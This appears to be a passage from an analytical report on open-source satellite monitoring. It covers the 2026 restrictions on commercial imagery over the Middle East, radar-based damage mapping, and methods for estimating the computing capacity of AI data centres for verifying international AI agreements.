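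Hiding things may also get easier. Allison and Herzog describe a race between technologies that help a country build a bomb in secret and technologies that help others detect it. They give each side a score and subtract:

advantage = ability to evade detection − ability to detect.

Allison and Herzog start evasion at 20 and detection at 50, scores they chose to reflect expert opinion. This gives evasion an advantage of −30, meaning that detection is ahead. In their model, evasion then improves quickly and smoothly because companies keep making better AI and manufacturing tools for other purposes, while detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis. Evasion can overtake detection if the jumps come too late, but they do not offer the model as a forecast of when or whether this will happen. Its assumption about detection may also be too pessimistic, because the same commercial progress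 in AI helps the people who analyse satellite images.

An undeclared site matters more in a country that has declared fewer nuclear weapons. Twenty hidden warheads would add about 1% to an arsenal at New START's limit of 1,550 and would hardly change the balance between Russia and the United States, but they would be the entire arsenal of a country that had declared none.

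## Loss of commercial imagery over the Middle East in 2026

Researchers outside government don't have their own satellites to search for undeclared sites, as some governments do, so they depend on companies and public space agencies for images. In 2026 many of them lost access to new images of the Middle East, where they had watched missile and nuclear sites for years. The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February. Five weeks later Planet, whose near-daily images had helped researchers find the Chinese silos, was withholding its new images of the war zone from most outside users.

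### From a four-day delay to an indefinite hold

Commercial imagery was available quickly at first. On 2 March CNN showed a smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon had described the attack. *Blind Spots* (2026), from the American journalism magazine CJR, gives the fullest account of what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Area | What Planet did |
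|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones | Delayed new images by 96 hours |
| 10–11 March | The same, plus all of Iran and nearby allied bases | Extended the delay to 14 days |
| 4 April | Iran and the wider conflict region | Withheld images indefinitely, backdated to about 9 March |
| Early July | Middle East | Reopened the archive |

Planet's explanation changed as the restrictions grew. In its first message to customers, which Al-Monitor (2026) quotes, the company cited the safety of people on the ground and did not say whether the government had asked for the delay. AFP's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) reports that Planet chose the longer delay after consulting experts "inside and outside of government". In April, Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold images voluntarily.

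Vantor, formerly Maxar, also restricted its images, but told CJR that it was following its own long-standing policy and had received no explicit request. That account is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement. The Pentagon and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, declined to answer questions about such requests, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).

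Planet promised to make exceptions to the hold, releasing images case by case for urgent needs or "in the public interest". In June its chief executive, Will Marshall, said all its "core customers" still had access to images of the area "straight away", according to Altagrove.

Around 4 July, Planet reopened about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, according to *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Kener, 2026). Customers under the hold had waited nearly four months for the oldest images. It is unclear how complete the reopening was. Militarnyi, summarising a New York Times opinion piece from November, describes access as only partly restored.

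### What researchers missed and what they recovered

Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that the hold removed independent checks in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when governments were still disputing what had happened. His example was a strike that killed 175 people at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Images available before the hold helped journalists conclude that the United States had probably carried it out, a conclusion the Pentagon at first disputed. By April, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), news organisations were reporting that a US military investigation had also found the United States responsible. In May the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told Congress that the investigation was still open.

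Washington Post reporters had to start from Iran's satellite images when they counted the damage to American bases. Iran had published images of more than a hundred strikes that it called successful. The reporters compared these with the latest high-resolution Planet images they could get and with lower-resolution European images, and found no sign of forgery. In older Planet images, they also found ten damaged structures that Iran's images did not show. Their total was 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment across 15 sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged.

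The count is good evidence that the damage was widespread, but much weaker evidence of how accurate Iran's missiles were, because Iran had a strong incentive to publish its hits and omit its misses. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said that with newer Planet images the team could have been more precise and fully confident that the Iranian pictures were genuine.

Missile factories change slowly, so researchers could recover more of what they had missed there. In October, Sam Lair, who was at the James Martin Center during the hold, and three colleagues published *Iranian Missile Production Infrastructure after Epic Fury* (2026) with the Foreign Policy Research Institute. They surveyed Parchin, Khojir and Shahroud, Iran's three largest ballistic missile production sites. They saw signs of activity underground, but only limited progress in clearing debris and rebuilding above ground.

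Lair and colleagues consider this broadly consistent with a Wall Street Journal report that Iran had resumed assembling missiles in tunnels, probably from stockpiled parts. The images show activity outside the tunnels but cannot confirm assembly inside them. Vehicles and fresh earth at a tunnel mouth could also mean that workers are digging or moving stores. They also picked the three sites partly because they have the most visible infrastructure, which makes them easier to assess but a poor guide to the rest of the industry. The United States and Israel had struck many plants that make missile components, and shortages of these parts could delay production even if the main sites recover.

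For sites like these, the hold mostly delayed the analysis. Planet's satellites kept taking pictures, and anyone with access to the reopened archive can look for the month when work resumed. But a researcher who cannot see a new tunnel entrance in the daily images has no reason to order a sharper picture of it, and if nobody takes that picture at the time, it cannot be recovered later.

### Free radar as a substitute

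Researchers bought some images from other suppliers. Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a single high-resolution image, and SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* (2026) describes European firms gaining customers among news organisations, insurers and energy traders. The main free alternative was Copernicus, the European Union's Earth-observation programme, which runs Sentinel-2 and the Sentinel-1 radar satellites.

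Sentinel-1's standard images of land have 10-metre pixels, but the radar cannot separate features less than about 20 metres apart. A large warehouse covers dozens of pixels, while a missile launcher covers only one or two, too few to make it out.

Bellingcat, a group that investigates using open sources, built a damage map of Iran and the Gulf from this radar. Bellingcat's *When Satellite Imagery Goes Dark* explains the method, which Ollie Ballinger of University College London developed. It involves no neural network. The software takes a year of radar images from before the war, works out how strongly each pixel normally reflects the radar pulse, and compares that with the pixel's readings since. In the usual form of such a test, the score is

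t = (m₂ − m₁) ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m is the average reading before (1) or after (2) the war began, s is the standard deviation and n is the number of images. Suppose a warehouse roof averaged 10 units over 30 images, with a standard deviation of 1, and has averaged 8 over the four images since, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The score is about −2.6. The sign only gives the direction of the change, and a large score either way suggests damage.

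Using several images matters because single readings are noisy. Bellingcat's charts mark the range that held 99% of a pixel's readings before the war. A city of 100 square kilometres has a million such pixels, so about 10,000 would fall outside their range on any one pass even if nothing had happened. Damage should keep a pixel outside its range across several images, but so should demolition work, which is one reason to check each result against another source.

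Bellingcat writes that the method avoids a common failure of AI, in which a model trained in one place does badly in another, because it compares each pixel only with its own past. This is mostly right, but someone still has to choose the score at which a change counts as damage. When *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* (2024) tested the method against a rival, it used a cutoff of 1.63, which was recommended for Ukraine and may not suit Iranian cities.

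Ballinger's method reached an AUC of 0.87 in a test on more than two million buildings in 30 cities where United Nations analysts had labelled damage. AUC is the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen damaged building higher than a randomly chosen intact one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* points out that the test treated every building without a damage label as intact, even if the analysts had missed the damage or the building was bombed after they finished. Some of the software's apparent false positives may therefore have been correct.

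A more serious problem is that AUC, unlike precision, does not fall when damage is rare. A detector with an AUC of 0.87 might catch 80% of damaged buildings and wrongly flag 20% of intact ones. Its precision would be 80% in a city with half its buildings damaged, but only about 4% in a city with 1% damaged. Several of the test cities were very heavily damaged. Strikes on Iran were more scattered, so a lone flagged building there is much weaker evidence of damage than one in Gaza.

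Clusters are more reliable, and Bellingcat recommends using the map mainly to narrow down where to look. At Khojir, the map marked large clusters on both sides of the complex, near areas where Iran reportedly made solid propellant and other fuel components. It also marked a warehouse at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, where a Sentinel-2 image showed a blackened patch on the roof. The map does not readily detect smaller damage, such as a drone's impact on the side of a tower block.

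Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek at Oregon State University ran a separate radar analysis that measures how well the fine detail of the radar echo matches between satellite passes. They told The Washington Post that they were probably missing smaller damage, and their method is not sensitive to damage on farmland, vegetated ground or undeveloped land. An isolated tunnel entrance on a mountainside could easily count as undeveloped land.

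The EU's free Sentinel images were also restricted. Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, found that since 28 March the EU had released images of Gaza and the eastern Mediterranean 24 hours late without announcing the delay. An EU spokesperson said the aim was to reduce threats arising from the war. The EU did publish a decision in July to delay images of part of the Gulf of Oman. The Council of the European Union's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) states that the United States had requested this delay on 26 May. Two weeks after publication, the EU declared the decision void, but Williams found that the delay continued.

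A one-day delay in imagery matters little for a damage map that Bellingcat updates once or twice a week, and even less for a survey of missile factories. It matters more for a reporter checking a government's account of the previous night's strike.

### Can a published image help an attacker?

Planet's stated fear was reasonable. An attacker can use a recent image of an airfield to see which aircraft are parked there and where, and an image taken after a strike to decide whether to fire again. Iranian strikes damaged at least 20 American military sites during the year. However, CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from an American company, and news organisations reported that Iran received targeting data from Russia and images from China.

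In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for providing satellite images to Iran. One of them, MizarVision, had openly published images detailing American military activity during the war. An attacker can skip much of the analysis when a company has already identified what an image shows. The case supports the view that publication can be dangerous, although the sanctions do not establish that a particular MizarVision image guided a particular missile. It also shows that a request to American companies can achieve little alone. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the places American firms had stopped showing.

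Some of the useful information came from online maps rather than new satellite images. In *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*, Vandermeersch (2026) examined four large bases for Bellingcat. Google Maps labelled the main headquarters and a gym at Camp Buehring in Kuwait, and Google reviews indicated when the gym was busiest. Iranian strikes destroyed both buildings. Vandermeersch confirmed the headquarters label using a photograph published by the US military. Such labels identify a building's purpose, which an attacker often cannot determine from a satellite image.

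Experts told Vandermeersch that the maps could have helped Iran choose targets, but that it would also have had other intelligence. To tell whether the maps did help, one would need to know how many labelled buildings Iran left alone and how many unlabelled ones it hit, as well as which labelled ones it destroyed.

Delaying the release of imagery mainly protects targets that move. A parked aircraft may be gone within hours, so a two-week-old picture is nearly useless for hitting it. A headquarters stays where it is, so an attacker can find it in a picture from before the war. Lair made a similar point to CJR, saying that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem" and that he was not sure the indefinite hold did. The longer hold could still hide a few things, such as repairs or a radar moved to a new permanent position, but that benefit is small compared with the loss of independent checks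 for four months.

### Who decides which claims can be checked

Selective release of satellite images creates an imbalance in information that withholding them from everyone would avoid. After the war began, Vantor gave the press some sharp images, mostly of damage to Iranian sites. In early March, one of its executives wrote that widely available images make it "much harder to obscure what is actually happening". Within days, Vantor stopped its occasional releases of images from the Gulf. Outsiders could then check American claims about damage to Iran more easily than those about damage to American bases.

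Lair guessed that embarrassment was behind the indefinite hold. Nobody has produced a document showing that, and officials may have sincerely feared for their troops. Either way, the imbalance is a problem, because a government that can choose which images appear can make its true claims easy to confirm and its false ones hard to refute. Ballinger and Toombs (2026) argue in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* that companies comply because the American government is their biggest customer.

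A formal order would have had to meet a stricter standard. Since 1992 the licences of American satellite companies have allowed the government to order them to withhold images for national security, a power known as shutter control. The government has never formally used it, and a 2020 update requires any restriction to apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". The voluntary request had no such limits and covered much of the region indefinitely. The House Intelligence Committee has since asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. Ballinger and Toombs think such a plan could give officials more leverage.

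Common Space, a charity co-founded by former Maxar project manager Bill Greer, hopes to launch a satellite for journalists and aid groups from a country outside American control. It still has to raise the money. It will also need to choose the country carefully, since the European Union delayed its own free images at the US government's request.

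## Monitoring AI data centres from open imagery

Several researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit the largest AI data centres or require countries to declare them. These centres are groups of buildings filled with specialised chips. Each takes a year or two to build and needs heavy cooling and a big electricity supply, so a four-month hold on new images, like Planet's, might delay its discovery but probably would not prevent it.

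Researchers outside government already track dozens of AI data centres, mostly by eye. Most owners currently have little reason to hide their sites, and many announce them, but an agreement that capped computing would give some a reason to keep theirs secret.

### How Epoch AI finds a site

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, has run a public database of AI data centres since November 2025. It covers 96 sites, whose computing equipment could draw 15.1 gigawatts.

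The search usually starts with text rather than images. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, staff learn of sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. Staff sometimes find one site while looking for another, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio.

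Three features help analysts tell an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators beside it, and a substation that connects it to the grid. Analysts use free Sentinel-2 images to date land clearing and roofing, and buy images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less to count the fans.

Permits also show what a company plans to build. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its backup generators burn diesel. The permit lists the number and size of the generators, which companies often choose to match the site's peak demand. Generator capacity is becoming a less reliable guide to that demand, because some of the largest sites have much less backup power. Plans also change, so staff compare the permits with images of what the company has built.

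For Stargate, the OpenAI and Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates of the power each building could draw. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts (MW), and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Some of the estimates came from Epoch's own models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate disclosures would be.

### How much of the world's computing is covered?

On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. A year earlier the estimate was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

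Epoch gets this percentage by comparing the computing capacity at its sites with an estimate of the capacity of all AI chips sold. It is a kind of recall, measured by computing capacity instead of the number of sites. Researchers looking for missile bases cannot calculate an equivalent, because they have no sales figures from which to estimate a country's total number of bases. The percentage does not show where the missing chips are, and they could be in a few large unnoticed sites or in thousands of small ones. Epoch also uses its estimates of chip sales and ownership to work out which chips many of the sites contain, so an error in those estimates could affect both sides of the comparison.

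Other trackers cover more sites in less detail. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its data, has mapped more than 1,000 data centres of all kinds in China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's total capacity at over 24 gigawatts and notes that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* compiles public information on 775 projects outside the United States. For American sites, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) began with a commercial list of addresses, and people checked an image of each one to see whether the building could plausibly be a large data centre.

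### Could a network do the searching?

No team seems to have published both a network trained to find data centres and its error rates in 2025 or 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) calls automated detection "primarily conceptual". Vantor (2026) advertises software that detects objects and changes around data centres, but it monitors sites whose locations are already known. Epoch uses AI in its searches, mainly to look through permits and other documents.

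Training examples should be easier to collect than they were for missile bases. Epoch's 96 sites are about as many as the 94 air-defence sites the Missouri team used for its search, and many of Epoch's contain several buildings. Teaching a network to reject warehouses would be harder, because they are also large buildings with flat roofs. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that a big building with only lorries and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Software could use such clues the way Cannaday and colleagues used launchers to confirm air-defence sites. But warehouses are so much more common than AI data centres that most of the sites the software flagged would probably still be false positives.

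Images sharp enough to show individual fans would be expensive to buy for a whole region. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at $15, covering Inner Mongolia once would cost about $18 million. In Sentinel-2's free images, a site of 100,000 square metres covers about 1,000 pixels. A cheaper search would use these images to find large new buildings and buy sharp images only of those, though it would miss a data centre in an old building.

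### From cooling fans to computation

In Epoch's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) show how an image can lead to an estimate of computing capacity. They found nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones of the Huawei campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. They excluded the buildings in the North zone, which had few cooling towers and so were unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. Four apparently complete buildings in the other zones had dense cooling equipment.

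Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, so the cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much power the computers can use. Epoch took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity depends on features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of the fans. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

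where IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. For the four buildings, this came to 286 MW.

The racks may not all be full, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the database entry for the site, applies the occupancy rate reported for the surrounding development area, about 76%, which reduces the estimate to 216 MW. Excluding one building that had shown no sign of operating reduces it to 170 MW. The evidence that the other three were running includes water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" around some fans, which indicate movement, as the separate coloured images of the Chinese balloon did.

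Epoch converts power to chips with the formula

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead).

The overheads cover the other parts of each server and the equipment that connects the servers. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. This gave 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, with an average of about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the other equipment.

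To compare different chips, Epoch uses the Nvidia H100 as a unit. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. An H100 can perform at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI. The site's theoretical peak is therefore

81,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

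Epoch thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The low and high figures below apply that factor to the power and leave every other assumption unchanged.

| Step | Low | Central | High | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power of four buildings | 204 MW | 286 MW | 400 MW | Analysts identified the cooling equipment correctly |
| Power for occupied racks | 154 MW | 216 MW | 302 MW | The area's 76% occupancy applies to this campus |
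| Three operating buildings | 121 MW | 170 MW | 238 MW | Moving fans mean that a building is in full use |
| Chips | 81,000 | 113,000 | 158,000 | Each needs 1.5 kilowatts in total |
| H100-equivalents | 58,000 | 81,000 | 113,000 | Nearly all are 910Cs, at 0.76 each |
| Peak operations per second | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | Huawei's performance figures are right |

Cottier and Bye's own range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. It is wider partly because it is a 90% range, and presumably also because it allows for mistakes in the later steps. For example, if ordinary servers used half the power, the site would have about 40,000 H100-equivalents.

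An estimate of a site's computing capacity can show whether it could break a limit on training, but not whether anyone has tried. Suppose an agreement banned training any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the Horinger chips could sustain 40% of their theoretical peak, the site would reach that limit in about 18 days, or between 10 and 41 days across Cottier and Bye's range. The estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the site could break the rule within two months.

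### Checking the estimates

Epoch has compared its cooling model with a known cooling capacity in two cases, and calls the results "near-perfect". One was a building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. Epoch estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW from seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, converts to about 212 MW.

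This is good evidence for the model's estimate of cooling capacity, but not for how much power the computers use. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building there, well under half the cooling capacity. Spare towers might explain part of the difference. Epoch must have used other information to get from cooling capacity to IT power, and an analyst with only the image could have overestimated IT power by more than a factor of two.

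Where Epoch had another reference value, the model's estimates fell between 77% and 118% of it. Some of those references were also estimates, such as IT power calculated from a chip count. Epoch also adjusted the model using the reference data after finding larger errors, so the range measures how well the model fits sites it was tuned on. A better test would leave the model unchanged from now on and compare its estimates with the capacities disclosed by the owners of the next ten or twenty sites.

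Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and got 1.5 gigawatts. Staff noticed the mistake because that figure was impossible for a building that size, but they might not have questioned one that was only twice the true value.

Cottier and Bye checked that their chip count for Horinger was plausible given Huawei's production. They estimated that the site had used about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026. That rules out an enormous overestimate, but half or twice as many chips would also have been plausible.

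### Comparing promises with images

The Federation of American Scientists also used images to check companies' statements about construction. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and images from late May and June showed workers still laying them. The visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The images are strong evidence that the building was less advanced than Khazna's announcement suggested, although the company may have meant something narrower by "steel structures".

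Outside monitoring helped prompt xAI to start removing gas turbines from its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Photographs from a specially arranged flight in spring 2025 showed 35 turbines, but the available permits covered only 15. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began dismantling the extra turbines. It later won approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

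This case resembles what a public monitor might do under an AI agreement, but it was unusually easy. The turbines stood outdoors, where people could count them, and the permits gave a number to compare with the count. Chips are indoors and can't be counted this way. For Colossus, total power estimated from the cooling equipment was 200 to 500 MW, compared with an expected 300 MW. That range is too wide to be much use for enforcing a limit of, say, 350 MW.

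### Larger than a missile site, but easier to divide

Data centres are easier to find than missile sites. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the land needed for Stargate Abilene at more than 450 football pitches, or about 3 square kilometres. That is over 60 times the area of the largest air-defence site the Missouri network could handle. A launcher can leave its pad within minutes, while a data centre stays in place for years. Its owner also has to buy transformers and cooling equipment and usually needs a grid connection, so many people outside the company learn about the project.

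Data halls are harder to recognise than missile bases in one respect, because they resemble many ordinary buildings, while few civilian buildings resemble a ring of launch pads. Some also lack the visible cooling equipment that usually helps identify them. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious fans outside but can contain tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

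Reusing an existing building avoids the land clearing that often reveals a new site. The owner would normally still have to add cooling and power equipment, which analysts could notice if they were already watching the building. If they weren't, they would have to pick it out from the other large buildings in the area.

Dispersing chips across small sites is a bigger problem for monitoring. Colossus 2, a newer site in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW of IT power, or 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent. At that efficiency, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only 8.5 MW. The Federation of American Scientists thinks satellite tracking works best for sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and 50 MW would supply about 59,000 H100-equivalents. An agreement with a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents would therefore cover many sites too small to stand out in images.

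More efficient chips are making this harder. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power has doubled every ten months. If both trends continued, the power needed for a fixed amount of computing at record sites would fall by about 30% a year. A threshold in megawatts would then allow more computing each year, while a threshold in computing capacity would cover sites that were increasingly hard to see.

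### What an image can say about a rule

Thermal images can help show whether a finished building is in use. Chips that run constantly may keep a data centre within a narrow temperature range all day, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Satellite Vu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises images with 3.5-metre pixels that can reveal when a site starts operating, sometimes weeks before its owner announces it. The company, which sells these images, also promises monitoring "regardless of weather", although thick cloud blocks thermal infrared light.

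Even a perfect thermal image would show only that equipment was giving off heat. The chips might be training a model, answering users' questions or doing something unrelated to AI. As with missile bases, what is visible, what the site is for and whether someone has broken a rule are separate questions.

| Possible rule | What images could contribute | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Declare every large AI site | Large sites missing from the declarations | Small sites and data centres in ordinary buildings |
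| Build no new large sites | Cleared land, new buildings, added cooling | New chips in old racks |
| Keep each site below a set number of chips | A rough estimate of capacity | The type and number of chips inside |
| Train no model above a set amount of computation | Whether a site has enough capacity to do it | What the chips computed |
| Test each model before release | Nothing useful | Whether anyone ran the tests, and the results |

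Exposing equipment to inspectors' satellites, as Morić and Korda propose for missile silos, would at most help verify the chip limit. An owner could reveal the cooling plant or the racks during construction, but nothing exposed this way would show which model the chips were training.

### Where the proposals put satellites

Proposals for verifying AI agreements generally give satellites a supporting role. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates ordinary and thermal satellite images as feasible within a year, but considers satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. This seems somewhat too pessimistic given the case of Horinger, where the buildings looked alike but Cottier and Bye could separate the likely AI buildings by their cooling. The distinction is only probable, because other power-hungry computing, such as cryptocurrency mining,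 can also need dense cooling.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification and would use satellite images to help find hidden data centres, ideally followed by inspections of suspicious sites. Inspectors would check a building's design for concealed rooms, a practice borrowed from the IAEA's nuclear inspections, and cameras would watch for people moving or tampering with chips. According to the paper, searching for large sites is less useful now that developers can increasingly spread training over many smaller ones, but whistleblowers and records of each chip's successive owners could still work.

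*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts more weight on inspections, which it calls the gold standard in arms control. It recommends trial audits of data centres, limited to the largest clusters and designed to protect trade secrets. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing such secrets. Satellite monitoring avoids most of this problem because competitors can buy the same images.

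*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the most detailed role to states' own satellites. Under its draft text, which borrows language from older arms-control treaties, countries would use national technical means and promise not to interfere with one another's. A technical body would also monitor compliance and give the United States and China everything it received or produced, to support their own checks. According to the draft's commentary, the IAEA has benefited from governments sharing intelligence, including satellite images of Iran's undeclared enrichment work.

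Outside researchers could contribute to monitoring without a formal role. The LessWrong post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes combining public signals such as equipment imports, building permits, electricity use, job advertisements and satellite images. Epoch already uses several of these. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that international organisations include satellite images in future verification, and that local groups use them to check whether companies keep their legal commitments.

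### Should the monitor be public?

A public monitor would be most valuable to countries that could not check a finding themselves. If the United States and China accused each other of hiding data centres, smaller members of an agreement might have to choose between two secret assessments. A database with dated images and open calculations would let them examine the evidence. A public monitor could also embarrass a government that ignored violations by its own companies, which might be difficult for a monitor that answered to that government.

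Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is difficult to determine the number and type of chips or how much electricity they use. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates. Epoch's work since then has shown that broad estimates are possible, but Heim and Pilz's objection remains strong for any rule with a precise limit. Under a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents per site, the central estimate for Horinger would be well below the limit, but Cottier and Bye's range implies roughly a one-in-four chance that the site exceeded it. A monitor could not confidently accuse Huawei of a violation or clear it on that evidence.

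Declarations would make outside research more useful, because researchers could add up the chips at declared sites and compare the total with chip sales, as Epoch does to estimate its coverage. The sales figures would have to be very accurate. If companies had sold 20 million H100-equivalents and the estimate was uncertain by 10%, about 25 sites the size of Horinger could go unnoticed. The comparison might reveal a very large undeclared programme but could not rule out a small one.

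Publishing a labelled map of cooling plants and substations could help someone plan an attack, though a hostile government with its own satellites would learn little from it. A detailed description of the clues analysts use could help a data centre's owner evade detection. Researchers could reduce both risks by publishing their capacity estimates and general methods while sending unresolved suspicions to inspectors first, but outsiders would then have to trust them about the cases they held back.

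The monitor's independence would need protection too. Image suppliers can stop selling pictures at a government's request, as they did with images of the Middle East. Epoch runs a free database but also sells custom research. So if it or a similar group became a monitor, it should disclose any work for the companies it watched.

Uneven access to documents may be the hardest objection to answer. Epoch's database consists mostly of American sites, and many American local governments publish permits online. Cottier and Bye had Huawei documents and official announcements for the Horinger site, but still had to infer the number of chips from cooling equipment and estimated sales. A public monitor would therefore probably find more undeclared construction in open countries, even if closed ones had just as much. An agreement could narrow the gap by requiring every country to publish the location,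 power supply and cooling equipment of each large site, all of which researchers could at least partly check in images.
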